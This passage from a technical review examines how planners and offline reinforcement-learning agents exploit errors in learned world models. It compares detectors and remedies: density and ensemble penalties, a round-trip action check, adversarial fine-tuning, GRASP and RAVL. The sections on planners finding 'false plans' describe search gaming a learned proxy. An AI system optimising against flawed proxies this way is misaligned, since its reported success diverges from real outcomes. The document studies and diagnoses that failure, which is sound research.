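| Share of actions outside the recorded range | Actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Nearest-neighbour distance did slightly worse than guessing on both tasks. A short calculation shows why a score of the last predicted state has so little to work with. Let ẑ be that state, z_g the latent state of the goal image, and s a score that changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

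|s(ẑ) − s(z_g)| ≤ L ‖ẑ − z_g‖.

CEM minimises the distance on the right. As that distance shrinks, the score of every plan, genuine or false, approaches the score of the goal image, which is a real picture and looks familiar. The measurements agree with the calculation. In all but one case on Wall and in 95% of cases on Cube, the predicted end of a false plan lay as close to the training data as a real frame does.

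The planner's objective in this test did not include the density score, so CEM did not select plans for a low score. The score ended up low because the goal was a familiar image. This is worse for a density signal than most of the cases described so far, where the planner at least had to find a region in which the signal was wrong.

But the inequality covers only the last state. A false plan must contain at least one step where the planned action would not lead to the predicted next state. A score computed from the action and the states before and after it could in principle detect that step, as the better density signal in Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy's car experiment often did. None of the scores in Tian's table combines predicted states with actions. The two simple action scores did best on Wall, where many false plans use unusually large actions, and were close to useless on Cube, where only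 3% of actions fall outside the recorded range.

### A poor detector can still be a useful penalty

Tian's group tested the density scores as detectors but the ensemble signal as a penalty inside the search. A detector has to compare plans from different problems, whereas a penalty only has to rank the candidates for one problem.

Suppose there are 50 problems, each with one genuine and one false plan, and the false plan always scores 0.2 higher than the genuine one. Suppose also that scores differ between problems by much more than 0.2, because some goals are rarer in the data than others. A false plan then outscores a genuine plan from another problem only half the time, and the AUROC is ½ + 1/(2 × 50), or 0.51. With a suitable weight, a penalty based on this score would still lead the planner to choose the genuine plan in all 50 problems. The AUROCs of 0.47 and 0.46 therefore suggest that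 nearest-neighbour distance would make a poor alarm, but they don't show how well it would work as a penalty.

Jing and Boularias did use a density signal as a penalty with DINO-WM. They trained a variational autoencoder on the latent states of real images and took its reconstruction error as a measure of novelty. For a plan with predicted states z_i, their CEM minimises

L = L_g + w Σ L_r(z_i),

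where L_g is the distance from the last state to the goal, L_r is the reconstruction error and w is the weight. Because the sum covers every predicted state, the penalty can catch a plan that passes through strange states on its way to a familiar end. They deliberately trained on little data, 100 trajectories in two of the three tasks. The final arrangement came closer to the goal by 7% when the robot pushed small particles, by 27% with a rope and by 42% with a cloth.

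These averages cover five scenes per task, and each is the best result from four positive penalty weights, apparently chosen on the same scenes. For the cloth, the remaining distance went from 9.2 without a penalty to 7.4, 5.4, 8.2 and 6.1 as the weight rose, which looks more like noise than a trend. The density penalty probably helped somewhat, but Jing and Boularias did not execute the plans after each iteration, so we cannot tell whether a longer search would have found false plans that the penalty missed.

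To build the ensemble penalty, Tian's group trained four more predictors for Wall and added the disagreement among all five, including the released one, to the planning cost. Success after 30 iterations rose from 0.39 to 0.61, slightly above the 0.56 that CEM alone reached at its best iteration. They did not test a density penalty on Wall or score disagreement as a detector. They also did not report the ensemble's results at 60 iterations, where its own errors would probably show.

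### Positions that disagree with the pictures

On Wall, the researchers traced the false plans to a fault in the released data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the recorded images but only one in the positions stored with them. DINO-WM, which can include such measurements in its latent state along with the image features, learned both rates. Its validation loss looked normal, presumably because the held-out data contain the same mistake.

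The model therefore underestimates by half how far an action moves the position. If a planner relied on the position alone and the goal were 8 units away, it would choose actions that add up to 8, and the agent would travel 16. The false plans on Wall use actions that are too large. Clipping every action to the recorded range raised success from 0.39 to 0.52, but the adversarial rate was still 37%, so many false plans didn't need extreme actions. On Cube, clipping didn't change the adversarial rate, and nobody has traced the cause of the errors there.

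Correcting the positions made a much larger difference. After Tian's group fine-tuned the model on positions taken from the simulator, CEM solved 0.82 of the problems and its adversarial rate dropped from 52% to 5%. Fine-tuning on positions read off the images gave 0.85 and 3%. To control for the extra training, the group also fine-tuned the model on the original labels. On a set of 50 problems, CEM then solved only 0.42, compared with 0.84 with corrected labels. This is strong evidence that the planner was exploiting errors the model had learned from incorrect position labels.

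It also makes Wall a natural test of joint error. The ensemble penalty recovered about half of the gap between the original model and the corrected one. This is surprising because the four extra predictors probably learned from the released positions. If so, they should all have learned the wrong rate, and the penalty should have done very little.

Perhaps the ensemble members agreed about ordinary actions and disagreed about large ones, where each had to extrapolate. The penalty would then have discouraged oversized actions without detecting the wrong rate, much as clipping does. If so, the remaining 0.21 gap between the ensemble and the corrected model would come largely from errors the members shared about ordinary actions. But a penalty weight that was too small could also explain the gap. Tian and colleagues did not test whether all members had learned the error. An easy test would be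 to give each predictor the same ordinary action and compare how far it moves the position.

### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues propose a three-step fix that they call the round-trip check. A plan includes its actions, so the check tests whether those actions would produce the predicted movement. It uses neither density nor ensemble disagreement.

They first use the world model's encoder to convert pairs of consecutive real images from the dataset into latent states. They then train a small network g to recover, from each pair of states, the sum of the five actions the agent took between them.

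During planning, the world model rolls out each candidate as usual, and g reads a sum back from every pair of consecutive predicted states. If s(a_t) is the sum that the plan specifies for block t, and H is the number of blocks, the mismatch is

r(a) = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s(a_t)‖².

Suppose a block's actions add up to 10 in one dimension, but its two predicted states look as if actions totaling 4 would connect them. That block contributes (10 − 4)² = 36. A block whose predicted movement fits its actions contributes nothing.

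Finally, the planner adds the mismatch to the predicted cost ĉ and ranks the candidates by

ĉ(a) + β [σ(ĉ)/σ(r)] r(a),

where σ is the standard deviation over the candidates of the current iteration. With β = 1, the penalty spreads the candidates as widely as the predicted cost does, whatever units either is in. The penalised planner prefers a genuine plan to a false one if the difference in their mismatches, times the weight, is larger than the model's mistaken preference. For example, if the false plan's predicted cost is lower by 0.4 and its mismatch is higher by 0.8, any weight above 0.5 is enough.

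The idea comes from *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), which points out that the standard cost checks only the end of a plan, not the steps in between. Its network infers individual actions from the states before and after them, and the paper reports better planning with four world models on six tasks. Tian's group argue that individual actions are the wrong target for a model that predicts the effect of five actions at once. The blocks (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 0, 0, 0) both add up to 5. If only the total affects the next state, the network can't determine which block the agent used, and its best estimate is an average, such as 1 for each action. The second block then gets a squared error of 8 even if the world model's prediction is exactly right. On TwoRoom, a network that predicted the sums explained 96% of their variance on validation data, while one that predicted single actions did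 no better than guessing their mean.

The table shows success after one search without replanning, for all thirteen combinations.

| Task and world model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall, DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Reacher, LeWM | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
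| Cube, LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cube, LeWM | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| PushT, LeWM | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT, DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

(In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. In this version of Reacher, it moves an arm with two joints.)

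The check increased planning time by 0.2% on Wall and 3.1% on Cube. On Wall with CEM, it scored 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the ensemble penalty, and came close to the model with corrected labels. It also lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. At iteration 20, 80% of a predicted improvement was still real, compared with 44% without the check.

The check raised success in all seven combinations with an adversarial rate of 14% or more, but lowered it in five of the other six. Tian's group therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and using the check only where the rate is high. They estimate that this measurement requires executing plans for about 50 problems in a simulator or on a real robot. An agent with only a fixed dataset could not do this, so it would have to decide whether to use the check without knowing the rate.

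The check also works only by finding contradictions between a plan's actions and its predicted movement. It should therefore miss a false rule that the model applies consistently. In Suh's simulation with an unseen hole, the world model predicts that the robot will move through the hole exactly as commanded. Nobody has run the check on this case, but a network that reads the command back from the predicted positions would very probably recover it, so the mismatch would be close to zero even though the real robot was stuck.

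### Whether the check also weakens under search

On Wall, success with the check fell from 0.76 after 30 iterations to 0.65 after 60. CEM alone fell from 0.39 to 0.28, so both solved about 16 fewer of the 148 problems. The drop with the check is roughly twice the standard error expected from two independent samples of this size, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Tian and colleagues give no significance test for it.

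If the drop is real, the search had probably begun to find plans that failed even though their predicted movements fit their actions. The network g is a learned proxy like any other u, and CEM selects for low r as well as low predicted cost. Plots of r and the true cost up to iteration 60 would show whether r kept falling as the plans got worse.

Success with the check shows no such decline on the other tasks. After 60 iterations, it had gone from 0.79 to 0.82 on Cube and from 0.81 to 0.80 on TwoRoom. The world model has its large, systematic error on Wall, so that is also where getting past the check can most improve the result of a longer search, as the planner scores it.

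Adding candidates to each iteration did no harm, even on Wall. With 900 candidates per iteration and 30 iterations, the check reached 0.78 and CEM alone reached 0.45. That search computed 27,000 rollouts, while 60 iterations of 300 candidates computed only 18,000 and did worse. If the risk depended only on how many draws could hit a blind spot, the larger search should have done worse. The number of times CEM refits its distribution to its top-scoring candidates appears to matter more. A possible precaution is to use extra computing time for more candidates per iteration rather than more iterations, but the evidence is one comparison on one task.

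### Repairing the world model

Agrawal's group changed the world model and left the planner as it was. Their adversarial world modelling fine-tunes the model to solve

min_θ E [ max_δ ‖f_θ(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² ],

where z, a and z′ are a recorded latent state, action and next state, and δ is a small shift in the first two, found with a single gradient step. The effect is to make predictions vary less with tiny changes in the input, so a gradient-based planner has fewer false dips to fall into.

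They compared this with a more obvious remedy, which they call online world modelling. It runs the gradient-based planner, executes its plans in the simulator and adds the true outcomes to the training data. The table shows the percentage of 50 problems solved, with replanning.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online modelling | After adversarial modelling | CEM, original model |
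|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Training on data from the planner's own trajectories had no effect on PushT or Wall. On PointMaze it raised success but, unlike adversarial modelling, did not reduce the gap between predicted and true distance. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computing power alone will not make gradient-based planning work. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a single pass over 500 to 6,000 new trajectories, but the results still count against the assumption behind density penalties that a planner exploits a model only where data are missing.

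The 96% on Wall is not comparable with the 76% that CEM reached with the round-trip check, because Agrawal's agents replanned up to ten times and Tian's executed a single plan. With one replan, Tian's CEM reached 88% without any repair. Adversarial modelling keeps the recorded next state as its target, so it cannot correct positions that were wrong in the data. Nobody has measured the adversarial rate of a model trained this way, and a search of 30 or 60 iterations might still find the old error.

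This training also leaves the image encoder unchanged. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) study attackers who slightly alter a robot's camera images. They prove that if an encoder gives two images of different situations the same latent state, and some action has different results in the two, no predictor can be right about both, and they note that this includes adversarially trained predictors. A planner cannot alter the images, so their attacks don't carry over directly. But if the encoder gives two places similar latent states, a planner that measures its distance from the goal in latent space would treat them as similar too.

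### Repairing the optimiser

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* leaves the world model unchanged and alters the search. Its planner, GRASP, treats the intermediate states of a plan as free variables alongside the actions. In the simplest version of this approach, the optimiser would minimise

Σ ‖F(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖²,

with the first state fixed at the start and the last at the goal, so that the states gradually become consistent with the world model F. The model can then evaluate all the steps at once instead of one after another.

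When the optimiser can adjust the states in a plan, it can exploit an image-based model's sensitivity to small changes in those states. The researchers took states far from the goal and shifted them slightly along the gradient. The model then predicted that the agent would reach the goal in one step without taking any action. GRASP therefore blocks the derivatives with respect to the model's input states. To compensate, it rewards every predicted step for approaching the goal, adds random noise to the states, and periodically takes a short, ordinary gradient step through the whole rollout.

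In PushT with a horizon of 40 steps, blocking the state derivatives raised success from 46.6% to 59.0%. Without the ordinary gradient steps, success was 1.6%. Those steps use the state derivatives, so GRASP limits the use of these derivatives but doesn't eliminate it. The paper proves that some such compromise is unavoidable, because no differentiable objective can be independent of the state derivatives and still have as its minima only plans that are physically consistent by the model's own rules.

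CEM was slightly ahead at 40 steps, with a 61.4% success rate. At 50 steps, GRASP solved 43.4% of 500 problems, ordinary gradient descent 37.6% and CEM 30.2%. At 80 steps, GRASP solved 10.4%, gradient descent 6.4% and CEM 2.8%. Successful 50-step plans took a median of 15 seconds with GRASP and 96 seconds with CEM.

However, these percentages measure success under the learned world model, so CEM's failures on 70% of problems are mostly search errors, and GRASP makes fewer of them. The test also counts plans that Tian's group would call adversarial as successes, so GRASP's 13-point lead at 50 steps could come from working plans, false ones or both.

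## Two failures in which the signal was not fooled

Tian's group confirmed the cause of the false plans on Wall by correcting the position labels, but few studies have such a control. An agent with an uncertainty penalty can do badly for reasons other than the obvious one, exploitation of a blind spot. It can fail even with a perfect world model, or with a penalty that tracks the model's errors well but has little to do with the danger the agent faces.

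### A perfect model that made agents worse

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned world model in penalised agents with the true simulator and left the rest of the training unchanged. Most of the agents' scores fell, some almost to zero, whereas they should have risen if model errors had been limiting performance. On one Walker2d dataset, the group also blended learned and true predictions in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true dynamics, even though they tried values of λ from 1 to 200.

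Under the true model, the penalties disappear. The simulator is deterministic, so a perfect model predicts no variance for MOPO to penalise. Perfect copies of the model make identical predictions, so MOReL never stops a rollout and MOBILE's penalty is zero. All three methods become the same unpenalised procedure, so one set of runs represents them all. The table compares those runs with MOBILE's scores under a learned model. RAVL is the group's own method, and "medium-replay" data are the stored experience of an agent trained to a medium level.

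| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Penalised methods, true model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
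| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The average falls from 96.7 to 38.5. Sims and colleagues call this complete failure. That description fits Walker2d and two of the Hopper datasets, but not Half-cheetah, where two of the three scores barely changed. RAVL used five-step rollouts on Half-cheetah and one-step rollouts on the other six datasets. If the penalised methods did the same, rollout length may explain part of the difference between Half-cheetah and the other datasets.

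### How short rollouts leave some values uncorrected

These agents learn a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows action a in state s. For every stored transition, training moves the estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)).

The target includes the same function's estimate at the next state s′. This is safe only if training also corrects that estimate, which requires transitions that start from s′ or from states much like it.

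Suppose a robot moves along a line by at most 1 per step. The dataset covers positions 0 to 10, and every rollout starts from a recorded position and lasts five steps. A rollout can reach 14 in four steps and 15 in five, so positions between 14 and 15 occur only at the very end. They enter the stored data as next states, and training uses their values in its targets. But no stored transition starts from them, so training never corrects those values. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it sooner. An error-free simulator doesn't fix the problem, because the robot still never acts from these positions.

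If the network's estimate at 14.5 is 1,000 too high and γ is 0.99, an error of 990 passes to the previous step and an error of 951 reaches the start of a five-step rollout. The policy learns to choose actions with high values, so it steers towards the edge. Raising the value at 13.5 also tends to raise the network's output at 14.5, because the two inputs are similar, and this raises the next target for 13.5. If each unit added at 13.5 adds more than about 1.01 at 14.5, the values grow without limit.

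The group reproduced the failure on a flat plane where the next position is the current position plus the action. Full episodes last 30 steps, but the training rollouts lasted ten and started from a small central square. Returns improved for about 25 epochs and later collapsed, and the final policy moved to an arbitrary spot at the edge regardless of reward. When the researchers supplied correct values only at the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states used in training, the agent learned the task. This is strong evidence that wrong values at those states caused the failure, though only for a toy problem.

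Learned models show the same symptom. When the group trained agents on Walker2d without a penalty, the estimated values passed 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, false rewards could produce such values only if they were around 10⁸ per step. On three datasets, the agents collected average rewards of 4.89, 2.37 and 3.96 per step in the learned model, while the true rewards were 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96. Inflated reward predictions therefore cannot explain these values.

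### Moving the penalty from predictions to values

Uncertainty penalties probably helped in the original experiments because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where the world model is also uncertain. Sims and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with the disagreement among several value functions, which is high at edge-of-reach states. The correlations were 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. Even the highest leaves about three quarters of the variance unexplained, so MOPO's penalty is a loose substitute for one that targets edge-of-reach states.

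RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) drops the penalty on the world model. It trains an ensemble of value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest estimate in every target:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)).

Where training has corrected the values, the ten estimates are close together, so taking the minimum changes little. At the edge they spread out, and if they are normally distributed, the lowest of the ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations below their mean. This is an ensemble signal applied to values instead of predicted states, and it shares a familiar weakness of ensembles. If all ten estimates are too high, their minimum is too high as well. RAVL also includes a training term that encourages the value functions to differ, which should make shared overestimates less likely.

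Under the true model, RAVL averaged 96.0 on the nine datasets in the table. With learned models on twelve datasets, it averaged 77.3 without any penalty for model error, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE. Model errors therefore seem to be the smaller problem on these benchmarks. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the learned models there are unusually accurate, and that elsewhere an agent may need protection from both problems. On image-based tasks, they kept a disagreement penalty alongside RAVL because the penalty improved performance.

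### Which earlier failures need another look

Without a penalty, agents failed badly at MOPO's jumping task. Exploitation of the world model would explain the failure, but so would errors in the learned values that the short rollouts left uncorrected. The same doubt applies to other agents that learn values from short rollouts, but not to the planners tested by Boney's, Suh's and Tian's groups, which scored rollouts by predicted rewards or distance to a goal and had no learned value function.

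Longer rollouts reduce the problem. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, point out that repeated updates along an H-step rollout amount to a target of H predicted rewards plus γᴴ times the value estimate at the end. With γ = 0.99, that estimate's weight is 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. This is another reason the longer rollouts in Lu's experiments may have helped.

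Ni's group trained agents with no uncertainty penalty and used ensemble disagreement only to decide when to stop a rollout. The most permissive setting stopped a rollout when disagreement exceeded the highest value found in the dataset, which let many rollouts run for hundreds of steps. Stricter settings used the 99.9th, 99th or 90th percentile instead. As the threshold tightened, the average score over twelve D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5, and the agents that collapsed had severely overestimated values. If blind spots had been the main danger, stricter thresholds should have helped, or at least done less harm. The comparison somewhat favours the permissive threshold, because the group had chosen the other settings for it. Penalties still helped in some cases, and one raised the score on a Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8.

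Substituting the true model doesn't always settle whether model error caused a failure. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) tried it with MBPO, the algorithm that MOPO builds on, in an online setting where the agent keeps collecting real data. On several simulated robots, MBPO learned nothing with its own model and made progress with a perfect one. But on four of six tasks, even a perfect model did not let it consistently learn faster than the same algorithm without a model, so model error explained part of the failure.

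Their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), traced much of the model error to two training choices. The network learned rewards and state changes together on very different scales, so it learned the rewards poorly and predicted values near zero. It also predicted the change in state instead of the next state, which increased its predicted variance. Two variants of MBPO that filter or penalise uncertain predictions did no better than a random policy on a humanoid standing task until the researchers changed both choices. Underestimating a reward doesn't steer a planner toward it, so this wasn't exploitation either.

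### A disagreement penalty that raised collisions

In the edge-of-reach case, the penalty was zero because the model had no errors. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) describes a case where the penalty was active and seems to have made matters worse. A simulated robot crosses a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it senses by lidar, a ring of 32 beams that measure distance. At every step, the planner samples 50 action sequences, rolls each out for ten steps and executes the first action of the lowest-cost sequence. The cost is the predicted distance to the goal, plus a small term penalising large actions, plus λ times a risk term.

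Wang compared four risk terms over 200 episodes each: disagreement among three world models, the shortest lidar distance along the plan, the time until that distance fell below 0.4 metres, and the output of a small network trained on past collisions. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Weight λ | Disagreement | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Shortest lidar distance |
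|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Wang's explanation is that the models disagreed most in open areas with little data, while collisions happen at the edges of obstacles. Over about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was 0.108. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones, which Wang considers easy to predict once the robot has seen them. Disagreement detected collisions with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.97 for the learned predictor and 1.00 for lidar distance.

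Even a penalty that measures model error perfectly can lead the planner to a more dangerous route. Suppose one route crosses open ground, ends 2.5 metres from the goal and has a disagreement of 0.4. Another passes close to a well-mapped obstacle, ends 3 metres from the goal and has a disagreement of 0.1. With λ = 0, the planner takes the open route. With λ = 5, the penalized distance is 4.5 for the open route and 3.5 for the tight one, so the planner takes the tight route, where a small slip causes a crash. Disagreement is low there because the prediction is good, so the tight route is not a blind spot.

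The cost function also matters. With λ = 0 it has no collision term, so Wang's experiment uses disagreement to replace a missing part of the objective. By contrast, MOPO subtracts its penalty from a reward that is already supposed to cover everything the agent should care about. The result is a reason not to use model uncertainty as a general measure of danger, but it is little evidence about whether model uncertainty works for its original purpose.

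### How much weight the collision result can bear

The study is a single-author workshop paper that makes this comparison in only one simulated environment. The rise from 26% to 34% is 16 more collisions in 200 episodes. If the two sets of episodes were independent, that would be about 1.75 standard errors, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wang used the same starting layouts in both sets, which could make the comparison more precise, but reports no test of the difference. The intermediate rate of 30% at λ = 1 is consistent with a steady rise.

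The 26% baseline in the table is harder to accept, because no result in a separate comparison of world models matches it. In that comparison, with the same planner and no risk term, the three-model ensemble collided in 38% of episodes and the three other types of model in 12% to 18%. The unexplained gap between 26% and 38% is larger than the effect attributed to the penalty. Two of the other models collided in at most 14% of episodes, the rate achieved with the learned collision predictor.

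The fall from 26% to 14% is a reduction of slightly less than half, not the order of magnitude Wang describes. The lidar term did cut collisions by more than a factor of ten, but it calculates distances from a map of the current obstacles, information that disagreement doesn't contain. Its perfect AUROC is unsurprising because distance to an obstacle is what defines a collision. The learned predictor's listed inputs are the robot's position, orientation, velocity and action, yet the obstacles are placed randomly in each episode. It is hard to see how a network without obstacle positions could reach an AUROC of 0.97, unless its inputs contain more than Wang lists.

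The study also doesn't establish that disagreement accurately reflected model error, because Wang compared it with closeness to obstacles, not with prediction error. A robot that sees only lidar readings can't predict exactly where a moving obstacle will go next. If all three models mispredict that motion in the same way, the low disagreement near moving obstacles would come from a joint error. A misdirected penalty is more likely, because disagreement tracked the obstacles so weakly, but the data are consistent with both explanations. Wang limits the claim to partly observed settings with abrupt costs and expects uncertainty penalties to work better elsewhere.

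### Tests that separate the causes

The natural first test is to replace the learned model with the true one. If the failure persists or grows, as in Sims's experiments, something other than model error must explain it. But the replacement also sets the penalty to zero, so the extra collisions in Wang's result would disappear whether the penalty was fooled or misdirected. A better test would roll out the plans in the simulator and still compute the penalty from the old ensemble. If collisions still rose with λ, errors in the predicted rollouts could not be the cause.

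One can also keep the learned model and penalise its true error instead of an estimate, as Yu and colleagues did in MOPO's appendix. If the agent fails just as badly with that penalty, the failure is not due to blind spots in the uncertainty estimate.

Varying the search budget gives weaker evidence. Success on Wall fell as the search continued, but Sims's agent on the plane also got worse with further training, even though its model had no errors. Rollout length is a better guide, because longer rollouts usually expose an agent to more model error while reducing its reliance on uncorrected values. A misdirected penalty should do harm even in a small search, since ranking even a few candidates by the wrong quantity favours the wrong ones, whereas a rare blind spot takes many draws to find. Wang varied the number of candidates and the planning horizon, but only to compare world models, not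 risk terms.

The most direct test compares the signal with the model's true error before and after optimisation. Lu and colleagues ran a similar test, but they had trained their exploiting policies without a penalty. The test needs inputs from both ordinary plans and plans optimised for r − λu. A lower correlation could mislead here, as it could in Lu's results, so comparing errors at the same value of u is safer. Suppose inputs with u below 0.1 have an average error of 0.05 in ordinary plans. If the average error for such inputs is 0.9 in optimised plans, the search has found blind spots. If it is still 0.05 and the robot keeps crashing, the fault is in the objective or the value estimates.

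Wang proposes a simpler check that rejects any signal whose correlation with the real outcome is below 0.3 on held-out data, or whose AUROC is below 0.65. Disagreement would have failed on both measures in the navigation task. The check can catch a misdirected signal before anyone uses it, but a signal that passes could still fail later, because the held-out data contain none of the plans that a search against that signal would find.
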